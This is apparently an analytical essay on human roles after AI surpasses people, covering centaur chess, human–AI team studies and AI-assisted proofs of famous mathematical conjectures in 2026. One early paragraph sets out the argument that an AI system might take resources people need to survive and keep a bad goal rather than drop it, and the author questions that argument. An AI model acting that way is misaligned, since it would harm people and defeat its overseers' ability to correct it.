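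An old idea can still be right, and Dickens notes that self-copying machines must be possible because living things are examples of them. But that doesn't mean anyone will want to build them. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, which is about 44 doublings. If energy use doubled every year, people or machines would need the Sun's entire output in 44 years. If it doubled every 35 years, they would need it in about 1,500. A forecast of Dyson spheres therefore requires demand for energy to keep growing through all those doublings, and Keynes's essay shows how hard it is to forecast demand.

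Hopes for shared wealth raise the same question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* mentions enough abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. Cheap robots and better medicine could plausibly provide much of that, but they can't satisfy the competitive wants Robert Frank described in reply to Keynes, such as a house near the best school.

Dickens expects close to 100 percent unemployment even if AI only reaches the level of a very able human. His forecast uses a measure from today's economy, the official unemployment rate, which counts only people who are looking for a job. If everyone lived on a share of the income from machines and nobody wanted a job, the rate could be zero. For people to be out of work against their will, AI has to do nearly all jobs for less than a person can live on, laws and customers must reserve few jobs for humans, and people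 must lack another income. The last condition depends on politics and can't be predicted by measuring AI's abilities.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas quotes Martin Ford, who argues that full automation must eventually lead to economic decline because the people who lose their wages are also the customers. But the growth forecasts Imas looked at were all positive. Ford's mechanism works only if nobody replaces the missing customers. Governments could hand out money, and owners could spend more on new machines. AI systems might also buy things for themselves, a possibility Kulveit says economists overlook, and the economy could then boom while the people without wages went hungry.

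Human extinction is the gravest of these predictions. The serious argument for it is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, so an AI system might take what people need to survive without hating them or wanting to rule. This argument doesn't depend on the image of a machine conqueror, which clearly owes something to human wars. Dickens adds a step, arguing that a system wouldn't abandon a bad goal after thinking about it, because doing so would make the goal harder to achieve. That explains why a bad goal might last, but someone who predicts extinction must also explain why developers would fail to notice the goal in time, why people couldn't stop the system, and why it would need so much that nobody could live on what was left.

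## Chess after the machines became stronger

Chess has grown enormously even though machines have been stronger than human players for about twenty years. Humans first lost their place as the best players and later, it seems, the ability to improve on a machine's play.

### From Deep Blue to the freestyle tournaments

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's computer Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 but lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. The contest stayed close for a few more years, with three human–computer matches drawn in 2002 and 2003. In 2006 a program running on an ordinary desktop computer beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik. There has been no major human–computer match since.

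Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player is rated *d* points below another, the formula gives the weaker player's expected share of the points as

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

*AI in Chess* (2026), a page on a personal website, gives Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, or "engines", a rating above 3,700, about 820 points higher than the best human's. With that gap, the best human would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games against it, counting a draw as half a point. The gap is only a rough estimate, because engines get their ratings by playing each other and rarely play people.

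Kasparov responded to his defeat by proposing that people and engines play together. In "advanced chess", which he introduced in 1998, each player consults an engine and makes the final choice of move. Freestyle chess came later and allows teams with any number of people and engines. Players call such a team a centaur.

For a while, the human in a human-computer team, or "centaur", clearly mattered. In 2005 Arno Nickel, a Berlin publisher whose rating in ordinary chess never exceeded 2,128, won two games and drew one against Hydra, a supercomputer that one of its designers rated above 3,000. Nickel had many months to think and could consult his own computers.

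The Abu Dhabi company PAL Group sponsored eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that centaurs did better in them than the best humans or the best machines alone. Kasparov concluded that managing several engines well could make up for being weaker at chess.

The surviving games support the centaurs less clearly than their reputation suggests. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 freestyle performances with about as many by engines alone from the same years, using a 2013 version of Stockfish as the judge. Freestyle teams took 42 of the top 50 places when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly under half when ranked by the average size of their errors. A high match rate may partly reflect a style similar to Stockfish's, so the result on errors is a reason for caution.

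### Why human corrections stopped helping

A person improves an engine's play only by changing its moves, and a change helps only if the engine was wrong. Suppose the engine errs on a fraction *e* of its moves. Its human partner spots and repairs a fraction *c* of those errors, but also replaces a fraction *f* of the good moves with worse ones. If a repair gains as much as a spoiled move costs, she helps the team only when

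*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The figures below are invented to show how the balance shifts. In each row she spoils one good move in a hundred.

| Per 1,000 moves | Engine's errors | Errors she repairs | Good moves she spoils | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early engine, she spots 40% of errors | 50 | 20 | 9.5 | +10.5 |
| Better engine, she still spots 40% | 5 | 2 | 10 | −8 |
| Better engine, she spots 10% | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | −9.5 |

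She is as good at chess in the second row as in the first, but the engine makes fewer errors for her to find, while she has just as many chances to spoil a good move. To break even in the second row, she could spoil at most one good move in 500. The third row is probably closer to what happened, because as engines improve, the errors that remain are the ones people find hardest to see. She can avoid doing harm by accepting every engine move, but then the team would play just as well without her.

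Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, call a person in this position an "asymmetric error channel", because she has few chances to improve a superior choice and many to make it worse. They add that she may still be useful in other ways, such as choosing the tools or setting the goals. They cite a study of conventional, centaur and engine tournaments, which found that ordinary chess skill predicted success less well when strong engines were involved, and that skill at selecting and tuning engines began to matter.

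A person could usefully choose between engines because when two engines disagreed, at least one had missed the best move, so the person no longer had to search for errors unaided. The economist Tyler Cowen reports in a Marginal Revolution post, *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), that which engine to trust matters again because leading engines now work on quite different principles, but that software now makes the choice. If people become useful at a higher-level task, machines may learn to do that task too.

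Shoresh's experiments suggest that a much weaker partner could in principle add something. He combined Leela, an engine trained by playing against itself, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, and found a high potential for the pair to outplay either alone. A weaker player sometimes prefers the better move, but the team benefits only if it recognises when this happens, which a person who can't tell when the engine is wrong can't do.

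### When the advantage disappeared

There is no firm date for when centaurs, teams of a human and a computer, lost their advantage over computers playing alone. The Abu Dhabi series ended in 2008, before that advantage disappeared. Two sources give anecdotal dates. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* reports Cowen's view that in 2008 a person with a computer was generally better than a computer alone over a 90-minute game, and that this was ceasing to be true. *AI in Chess* ends the centaur era at about 2014.

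Correspondence chess offers better evidence. Its players may take days or weeks over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines freely, so a person has ample opportunity to add to the engine's analysis. Jon Edwards, an American who won the federation's 32nd world championship in 2022, believes that he used to add something. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game from 2017 that he won with a new bishop move. He thought of the move and confirmed it with a computer. Other players and their machines had missed it because a shallow search showed it losing a piece.

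He says that neural-network engines then changed everything within about two years. In the world final he spent dozens of moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a pawn, as part of a plan he thought extended further ahead than the engines could calculate. The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, enough for his opponent to claim a draw. He tried another way, and the game was drawn.

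Edwards nevertheless denies that the best computers simply prevailed in that championship. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he says that his new ideas and long manoeuvres were "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He may be right about where the ideas came from, but his results don't show that they helped him win. He drew 14 games and won two. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an opponent's apparent clerical error when entering a move, and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from similar cases, the 120 games between other players produced only one win.

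Later finals have been just as even. The forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (Uski, 2023) reported 55 draws and no wins by late November 2023. Nine wins appeared in December, after one of the players died. The 34th final began in December 2024, and by August 2026, 54 percent of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws", according to Tani's report to the federation, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026). *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the share of draws at around 98 percent in many tournaments. Nickel, who had beaten Hydra, was introducing a trial of a scoring system that gives more points to the side with more material in a drawn game.

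We would expect this many draws if people now add nothing, but the draws don't prove it. Perfect play by both sides probably leads to a draw, so once every player has an engine that almost never loses, a small human improvement would hardly ever change a result. A direct test would match people using engines against the same engines playing alone, with equal hardware and thinking time, from openings unbalanced enough to produce wins. The federation's championships don't include that comparison, but they do show that removing the people would change very few results. They also suggest that people remained useful in the slowest form of the game until perhaps 2020, well after Cowen saw their advantage fading in 90-minute games.

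### Human–AI teams outside chess

Researchers have found a similar pattern in other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

This doesn't mean that AI made people worse. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish two comparisons, writing *P* for performance, *H* for the human and *A* for the AI:

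augmentation = *P*(*H* + *A*) − *P*(*H*)

synergy = *P*(*H* + *A*) − the larger of *P*(*H*) and *P*(*A*)

Suppose a radiologist alone reads 70 percent of scans correctly, the software alone 80 percent, and the two together 77 percent. Augmentation is 7 points, the pair's gain over the radiologist alone, and synergy is −3, because the pair does worse than the software alone. The radiologist has good reason to like the software, but the hospital would get more correct readings without her. Vaccaro and colleagues found positive augmentation and negative synergy on average.

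According to MIT Sloan, combinations of people and AI tended to do worse in decision-making tasks, and better in creative tasks and those where people were already better than the AI. Choosing a chess move is a decision, and modern engines are far better at it than people, so this pattern fits what happened in chess.

The experiments in the meta-analysis used systems from before mid-2023, so its results describe older AI. If the mechanism in chess is general, stronger AI should have made synergy in decisions rarer since then. But stronger systems can also explain their answers better, which may help people judge when to rely on them. The comparison in the meta-analysis is also demanding, since a manager often doesn't know in advance whether the person or the machine will do better.

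More recent chess research does little to settle this. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that human–AI synergy had received limited attention. One experiment they describe, published in 2025, tested another way of combining people and machines. Researchers extracted ideas from the chess program AlphaZero that were missing from records of human play and taught them to four leading grandmasters, who then did better on test positions. This augmentation lasts after the machine is switched off, but the experiment doesn't show that the players could improve on AlphaZero's own moves.

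### The growth of human chess

*Chess is booming* (Averre, 2026) reports that Chess.com, the largest online chess platform, had 35 million registered accounts in June 2020 and now has more than 277 million. Its users played almost 2.8 billion games in the third quarter of 2026, or about 30 million a day. Accounts overstate the number of players, since many people sign up and then stop playing. *CVC Capital Partners invests in Chess.com to support global growth* (PocketGamer.biz, 2026) gives the company's claim of 10 million daily active users, still a very large number for a game that machines play much better than people do.

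Stronger engines probably didn't cause the chess boom, which Averre credits to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and smartphones. But the growth does show that people still wanted to play after machines became better at it.

Professional chess also survived. Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov played a world championship match in Geneva in November 2026, sponsored by the software company Salesforce. Averre adds that few games are so popular yet so commercially underdeveloped, and that the new leaders of FIDE, the game's governing body, want to change this. The evidence that more people play chess is much better than the evidence that more people make a living from it.

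The engine-assisted game has had no such boom. In the *ICCF Services Director's Report to Congress*, Lockwood (2025) says that correspondence chess of this kind appeals to "no more than a few thousand worldwide", and lists proposals to abolish prize money and raise starting fees by half. Entries for the first stage of the world championship still rose by 23 percent in 2026, so the game isn't dying. Correspondence chess was already slow and specialised before engines arrived, so engines can't explain all of the contrast with Chess.com. But hardly anybody watches these games, even though the moves are far better than anything a grandmaster finds alone, so chess fans evidently want a contest between people more than they want excellent moves.

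That gives people a valued role, but only while organisers can keep players from using engines. A phone in a player's pocket is enough to cheat with, and online the opponent may have an engine open in another window. Observer's *How Chess.com Co-Founder Danny Rensch Turned a Centuries-Old Game Into a Media Empire* (2026) describes Chess.com's heavy investment in cheat detection and a 2022 cheating scandal involving Magnus Carlsen that became the subject of a documentary.

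### How far chess resembles other work

Commenters under *Gwern about centaurs*, a LessWrong post by avturchin, argued over whether we can learn anything about other work from chess. One objected that we can't easily generalise from games with limited options and full information to all human activity. The writer Gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had written books making that generalisation when centaurs were winning. The reply is a fair criticism of those who held up freestyle chess as the future of work, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if chess was a poor guide to other work in 2008, it still is.

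The inequality above applies beyond chess, wherever a person reviews a machine's answers and has no information that the machine lacks. In much technical work, the reviewer does have such information. An engineer may know that a supplier is about to go bankrupt, or that a client dislikes the design they requested. As long as the machine lacks this knowledge, the engineer can correct its answers even if it reasons far better than she does. This advantage shrinks if the machine gets access to the same emails and meetings.

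Chess also has a fixed aim, checkmate, so a person whose moves are no longer needed has almost nothing left to decide. Most work leaves people to decide what is worth pursuing, and even those who steer AI systems towards mathematical proofs choose which problems to attack. Chess therefore makes human contributions look more fragile than they may be elsewhere.

Chess tends to overstate how much people will value human involvement in other technical work. People will watch two grandmasters play for five hours, but tax accounting has no such audience. A client who wants a correct tax return has no reason to prefer one with human mistakes in it. Some clients will pay for a person they can talk to because they want company and someone to trust, but the popularity of chess is little evidence of how strong that preference is.

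A valued role also doesn't necessarily pay. According to Observer, Chess.com takes in about $150 million a year from more than 250 million members, which is at most 60 cents each. PocketGamer.biz puts its staff at just over 650. Coaches, streamers and professionals earn money from chess outside the company, but the great majority of players earn nothing from it. A programmer who loses her job to AI can keep writing code for pleasure, as millions of people keep playing chess, but she will still need another source of income.

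## Mathematics in 2026

In 2026 AI systems proved several well-known conjectures. Mathematicians had reason to expect more time than chess players had before programs overtook them, because chess has fixed rules and a fixed aim, while mathematicians choose their own questions and invent the concepts needed to answer them. Anyone who found a proof had normally been able to explain it, but the most famous of the 2026 proofs came from a mathematician who admits he hasn't mastered parts of it.

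### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not write papers on its own that equalled the best of the year. He stood to lose three times what he could win, so the bet made sense only if he was more than 75 percent sure of winning. In February 2026 he said he expected to lose.

Forecasts about the hardest problems did worse. Mathematician Terence Tao of UCLA had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Superforecasters gave a 10 percent chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. If November's proof counts, their Brier score is 0.81, a little better than the 0.95 for their Mathematical Olympiad forecast. The forecaster who gave a 60 percent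 chance that an AI would solve a Millennium problem during 2025 seems to have been about eight months early.

In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American replied in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. That was a fair description of the August result, but the proof arrived about three months later. Insiders misjudged the pace too. OpenAI reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it began training on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September, and that this surprised its own mathematicians.

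Exponential growth bias doesn't explain these misses well, because the forecasters had no agreed quantity to extrapolate. A conjecture is either open or proved, and nobody knew how far away a proof was. Tao explained in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. That describes how hard the problem is for people, and it suggests a distant date only if we assume, based on the past, that machines will find such connections about as slowly as people do.

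In May 2026 Litt argued that AI goes through lists of problems and solves the ones it can, while people work on a single problem in depth. OpenAI's October release of hundreds of results fits this description almost perfectly. But the difference didn't hold for the year's two most famous results, on fluid motion and on prime numbers. Each came from concentrated work on one problem, and AI did much of the in-depth work.

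### What has been announced and what has been checked

Mathematicians accept a result once experts have read the proof, understood it and found no error, which can take years. They can trust a formal proof much sooner, because a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. The computer can't check whether the formal theorem means what people think it means, so a person still has to do that.

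| | Claim | Formal proof | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem (OpenAI, 8 September) | Smooth fluid motion can break down in finite time | OpenAI published one in Lean | Disputed at first; no Millennium prize |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, 6 October) | Solutions or progress on 372 groups of problems | Covers about 42 percent of the main results | Varies by paper; OpenAI withdrew three within a day |
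| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude, 20 November) | Full proof | Several independent programs confirmed it | Lean experts certify it; mathematicians are still working out why it is true |
| Generalised Riemann hypothesis (same release) | Full proof | Covers one important family of functions | No separate certificate from the Lean community |

According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the Clay Mathematics Institute awards a Millennium prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and the solution has won general acceptance. The institute therefore can't award a prize for any of these proofs before late 2028, so the lack of one until then isn't evidence for or against them.

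The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved this breakdown can happen.

OpenAI's published Navier-Stokes proof narrowed the claim, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes OpenAI's result as a "forced" version of the problem, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows such a force in a proof of breakdown, so the result may still qualify, but it doesn't show that a fluid can break down without one. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University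 announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, with formal proofs for only some of them. It withdrew three a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also repaired proofs and corrected claims in fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

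The three withdrawals are 0.4 percent of the 722 papers, but this is a minimum because nobody had yet checked most of them. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) reports that some other papers have needed corrections because errors invalidated their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs not checked in Lean will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

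One result from the October release, a claimed proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", has received much closer attention, and number theorists have since worked through it. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech calls the proof a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas, although mathematicians had long expected to need new concepts.

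**The Riemann hypothesis.** Bernhard Riemann's conjecture of 1859 concerns the points at which a particular function, the zeta function, equals zero. It says that all of them, apart from a known set that causes no trouble, have a real part of exactly 1/2. This matters because these zeros determine how far the primes stray from their expected number. Write π(*x*) for the number of primes up to *x* and li(*x*) for the standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* above 2,657

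|π(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln(*x*) / (8π)

where the π on the right is the ordinary 3.14159. Up to a trillion, this allows an error of about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,262 out of some 37.6 billion primes, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). People could already check cases like this by counting. A proof guarantees the limit for numbers far too large to count up to, and turns the many theorems that assumed the hypothesis into established ones.

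Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. He had also tried to produce an ordinary written proof, but stopped after more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 50 years to read at 20 pages every working day.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Volunteers had checked it in four ways:

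- They confirmed that Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, which experts had already examined before anyone had a proof.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result without errors.
- Two independent tools compared the theorem Alpöge proved with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
- Several programs, written in different languages, checked the logic of every step. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false argument, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

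When several proof checkers written by different people all accept a proof, that is very strong evidence that it is correct, arguably stronger than most long published proofs ever receive. A referee can overlook a gap on page 90, but a faulty proof would pass these checkers only if all of them missed the same error. A mistake is most likely to remain in the statement of the theorem, which is short enough for people to read.

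News reports differ over whether Alpöge also proved the generalised hypothesis. In his note, he claims that he did and says he expects a further extension with more time. In its statement, the Lean community certifies only the original hypothesis. However, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian report on Sutherland's published log of the checks, says that the checks also covered the generalised version for all Dirichlet functions. These are close relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 3 and how many in 7. Many mathematicians use "generalised hypothesis" to mean the hypothesis for exactly this family, so in that sense the claim holds. It doesn't automatically hold for the wider families that others include.

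### What the people did

The three releases differ much more in what people contributed than in how famous the problems were.

| | Navier–Stokes | October manuscripts | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | OpenAI staff, who tried every open Millennium problem | Staff supplied about 4,000 problems; the model may have posed some itself | Alpöge, who had planned for it since he was a student |
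| Strategy | AI agents, using an approach that two mathematicians had developed | The model | Alpöge chose the setting; Claude supplied decisive steps |
| Steering | Staff began with easier problems, then added agents | Almost none | Alpöge, over about six weeks |
| Checking | Another AI model wrote the formal proof | OpenAI for some; outside experts after publication | Claude and Alpöge, then volunteers with several programs |

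OpenAI's staff first set nearly 100 agents to work on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction. After that succeeded in about 50 hours, they put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* adds that these agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and that another model took 17 hours to write the formal proof. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did about a century of continuous work in total.

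This particular run would not have happened without the people at OpenAI, but choosing the problem took little insight, since the Clay Institute had published its list in 2000. People outside the company may have mattered more. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa originally developed the approach the agents used. Willison (2026) recounts in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post about the announcement, that Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on closely related equations for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems.

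OpenAI denies that its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication. But the pair had used OpenAI's products while writing their drafts, and CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* quotes the company as saying it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from that use helped improve its models. Buckmaster said he wasn't accusing anyone. Even if no idea leaked, the rumour was useful because it suggested that a problem unsolved for decades might now be solvable. We don't know whether the agents would have succeeded that week without the rumour or any leaked ideas.

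People had far less to do in October. OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). An average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If each of the 372 groups answers one of the roughly 4,000 problems, the model succeeded on about 9 percent of them. The remaining human role was to choose the problems, and even that is uncertain. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or ran so far against what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. Infobae reports that the company didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

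The Riemann proof is the strongest case for a continuing human role. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes writes that, unlike other recent AI results, the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. In a newspaper report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell compares Alpöge, who guided the AI, to a very skilful jockey on a really fast horse.

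Alpöge began from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about simpler number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, in a strong sense that makes each solution count as *m* zeros. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted this way, so the equation has at most *D*/*m* solutions. If *D* = 1,000 and *m* = 50, for example, it has at most 20. You can confirm the value of *m* by differentiating the polynomial repeatedly, as in calculus.

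There is nothing to differentiate when working with whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute for differentiation, a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He is not an expert in some of the mathematics Claude used, and warns that his description of it might make no sense.

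Alpöge's guidance probably helped Claude find the proof, but nobody has published a comparison with the same model working alone. A rough comparison is with the earlier attempt that produced the August result as a by-product. Claude was asked to prove the hypothesis then, and Anthropic says it couldn't. With Alpöge's guidance, it succeeded by mid-November. But the model may have improved in between, and his announcement didn't say which version he used, so we can't separate the effect of his guidance from that of three months of progress in AI.

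If he did, the partnership resembles a freestyle chess team from the years when humans and programs together still beat programs alone. He could recognise a promising direction in the areas he knew, but elsewhere he had little chance of catching Claude's errors, so Lean checked for them instead. A stronger model might find the direction by itself, as chess programs eventually did. Either way, Lunt forecast that language models would make no important breakthroughs before the end of 2027, except by accident, and that can still prove right only if nearly all the credit goes to Alpöge.

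Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, also came close to proving the Riemann hypothesis, without AI. On the same Friday, he released an incomplete draft of about 900 pages after almost 12 years of work. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the proof credible and without major gaps. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof holds up, AI was not essential to proving the hypothesis, although AI produced a proof first.

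### Which roles mathematicians expect to keep

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes his conclusion that humans are "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". In effect, he is saying that he fails the removal test. He may well be right, but mathematicians as a group could still pass it for a while by steering AI systems, as Alpöge did, or by proving what the systems can't.

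The October release left thousands of problems unsolved, but people had failed to solve most of them too, so this doesn't show that people can solve them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures along with the successes. A list of the failures would let mathematicians test Aaronson's claim by working on those problems themselves. If they solved many that the model hadn't solved, they would still have a productive role in proving theorems.

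Litt also describes people going deep on single problems as a productive role, but the events of the autumn have weakened his account. Jeremy Avigad, who works on formal proof, urges mathematicians to keep up with the technology and prepare for the disruption. That is sensible advice, but it gives little indication of which work will still need them in ten years.

Tao calls the new situation "Math 2.0". He argues that proofs, once scarce, are now abundant, and that solving problems was only ever a proxy for what mathematicians were after. The proxy worked because a person who proved a hard theorem had almost always understood something new, so a university could hire based on published proofs and trust that it was getting insight as well. That assumption fails for Alpöge's 17 million lines, which establish a theorem but don't show a reader why it is true. Tao told CNN that using AI in this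 way is like jumping from the first ten minutes of a film to the last ten.

If the goal of mathematics is a list of true theorems, people may soon add little to it. If the goal is for people to understand why the theorems are true, it can't be achieved without them, as with the footrace. Tao's argument gives a good reason to prefer the second goal, because mathematicians said they wanted insight long before AI. But that goal guarantees only that people will learn mathematics, not that anyone will need them to discover or explain it.

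Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT say people should keep doing the work of understanding, judgement and stewardship. These are worth testing separately, because AI could take over some of this work and not the rest.

Human explanation is still clearly useful. Experts explained the quasi-Riemann proof to their colleagues, while Infobae reports that a specialist couldn't follow OpenAI's paper on one of his favourite problems. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's note reads as though an insane person wrote it, and that only the Lean proof makes it worth taking seriously. But AI systems could learn to explain proofs too, and a patient AI tutor that had read the whole literature might do it better than most professors. People would then lose a productive role, though their own understanding would be no less valuable to them.

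**Judging what matters.** Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant. A program could probably imitate some of this judgement, for instance by counting how many later proofs use a result. That works if "important" means useful for proving more theorems. If it means interesting to people, importance depends on how people react, which an AI system might predict but not decide.

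**Looking after the subject.** Someone has to correct the literature, give credit and train students. AI can do much of this work, including repairing its own proofs, but responsibility is harder to hand over. David Holmes co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI that thousands of mathematicians have signed. He notes that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions and would be embarrassed if someone found a mistake. An AI system can do the first three at least partly, but readers can't hold it to account as the fourth implies.

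The declaration says that credit and responsibility should stay with people. AI companies assign credit differently. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI signs its results with the company's name, Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind still names its researchers. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and to disclose how much of it they understand. Such a rule gives humans a role because people decided they should have one, and the role will last as long as mathematicians want it to.

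Some economists think the incumbents will lose control of their field. The past three months support this view more than the hope that mathematicians will remain in charge. OpenAI decided to release 722 manuscripts at once. Infobae reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell thought it should have announced the ones with Lean proofs first. At two weeks per manuscript, one expert would need about 30 working years to review them all. Alpöge published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect". Conrad called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand.

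Mathematicians have had some influence over OpenAI. More than 8,000 signed a statement criticising how the company announced its Navier–Stokes result, and an independent advisory group then published recommendations, which OpenAI says it drew on in October. The Association for Human Mathematics has asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. A boycott could deprive OpenAI of expert readers, though it probably would not stop the model from proving theorems. Losing those readers would matter only as long as the company wants mathematicians to accept its results.

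In all these cases, people still decided which problems to attack on a large scale, and what to publish and when. But many of these people were employees of two companies rather than mathematicians from the wider community. So humans as a group can keep making these decisions while the profession that used to make them loses much of its say.

Humans will probably keep a valued role too. Masullo said the imperfections in his draft show that a human has worked through it all along. People who enjoy mathematics have as much reason to continue as amateur chess players do, but research mathematics has no paying audience like that of a chess tournament. Universities could keep paying people to understand it, as they pay historians to understand the past, if they decide that this is worth the money. The mathematician Ken Ono, who left academia for an AI start-up, told an audience at Berkeley in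 September that students might graduate into a profession that no longer exists.

### Why mathematics went early

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because it has a reliable way of checking answers, needs no laboratory, and has centuries of results available as text.

The value of a checker is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose an AI system has a chance *p* of finding a correct proof in one attempt. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

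1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a thousand, a single attempt is nearly hopeless, but 10,000 attempts almost certainly include a correct one. The difficulty is to find it among thousands of wrong ones. If a check accepts every correct answer and also lets through a fraction *q* of the wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are correct = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*)

With a perfect check, *q* is zero and every accepted answer is correct. If the check passes just 1 percent of wrong answers, only about 9 percent of the accepted ones are right. At 10 percent it is 1 percent. A small weakness in checking therefore ruins the strategy of trying many times. (Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that lacks a crucial idea may fail every time, so the first formula is too optimistic.)

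The same check can help in training. A company can give a model thousands of problems, use Lean to grade the attempts and reinforce whatever worked, without paying experts to do the marking. The model can then learn from its own successes as well as from what people have written.

Because the work needs no equipment beyond computers, OpenAI could add agents and finish in 88 hours. A language model may also have read most of the literature that is online, whereas nobody has read all of number theory and geometry, and this makes it good at connecting results from distant fields. The quasi-Riemann proof, which combines known ideas, looks like an example. Scientific American reports that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August also used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

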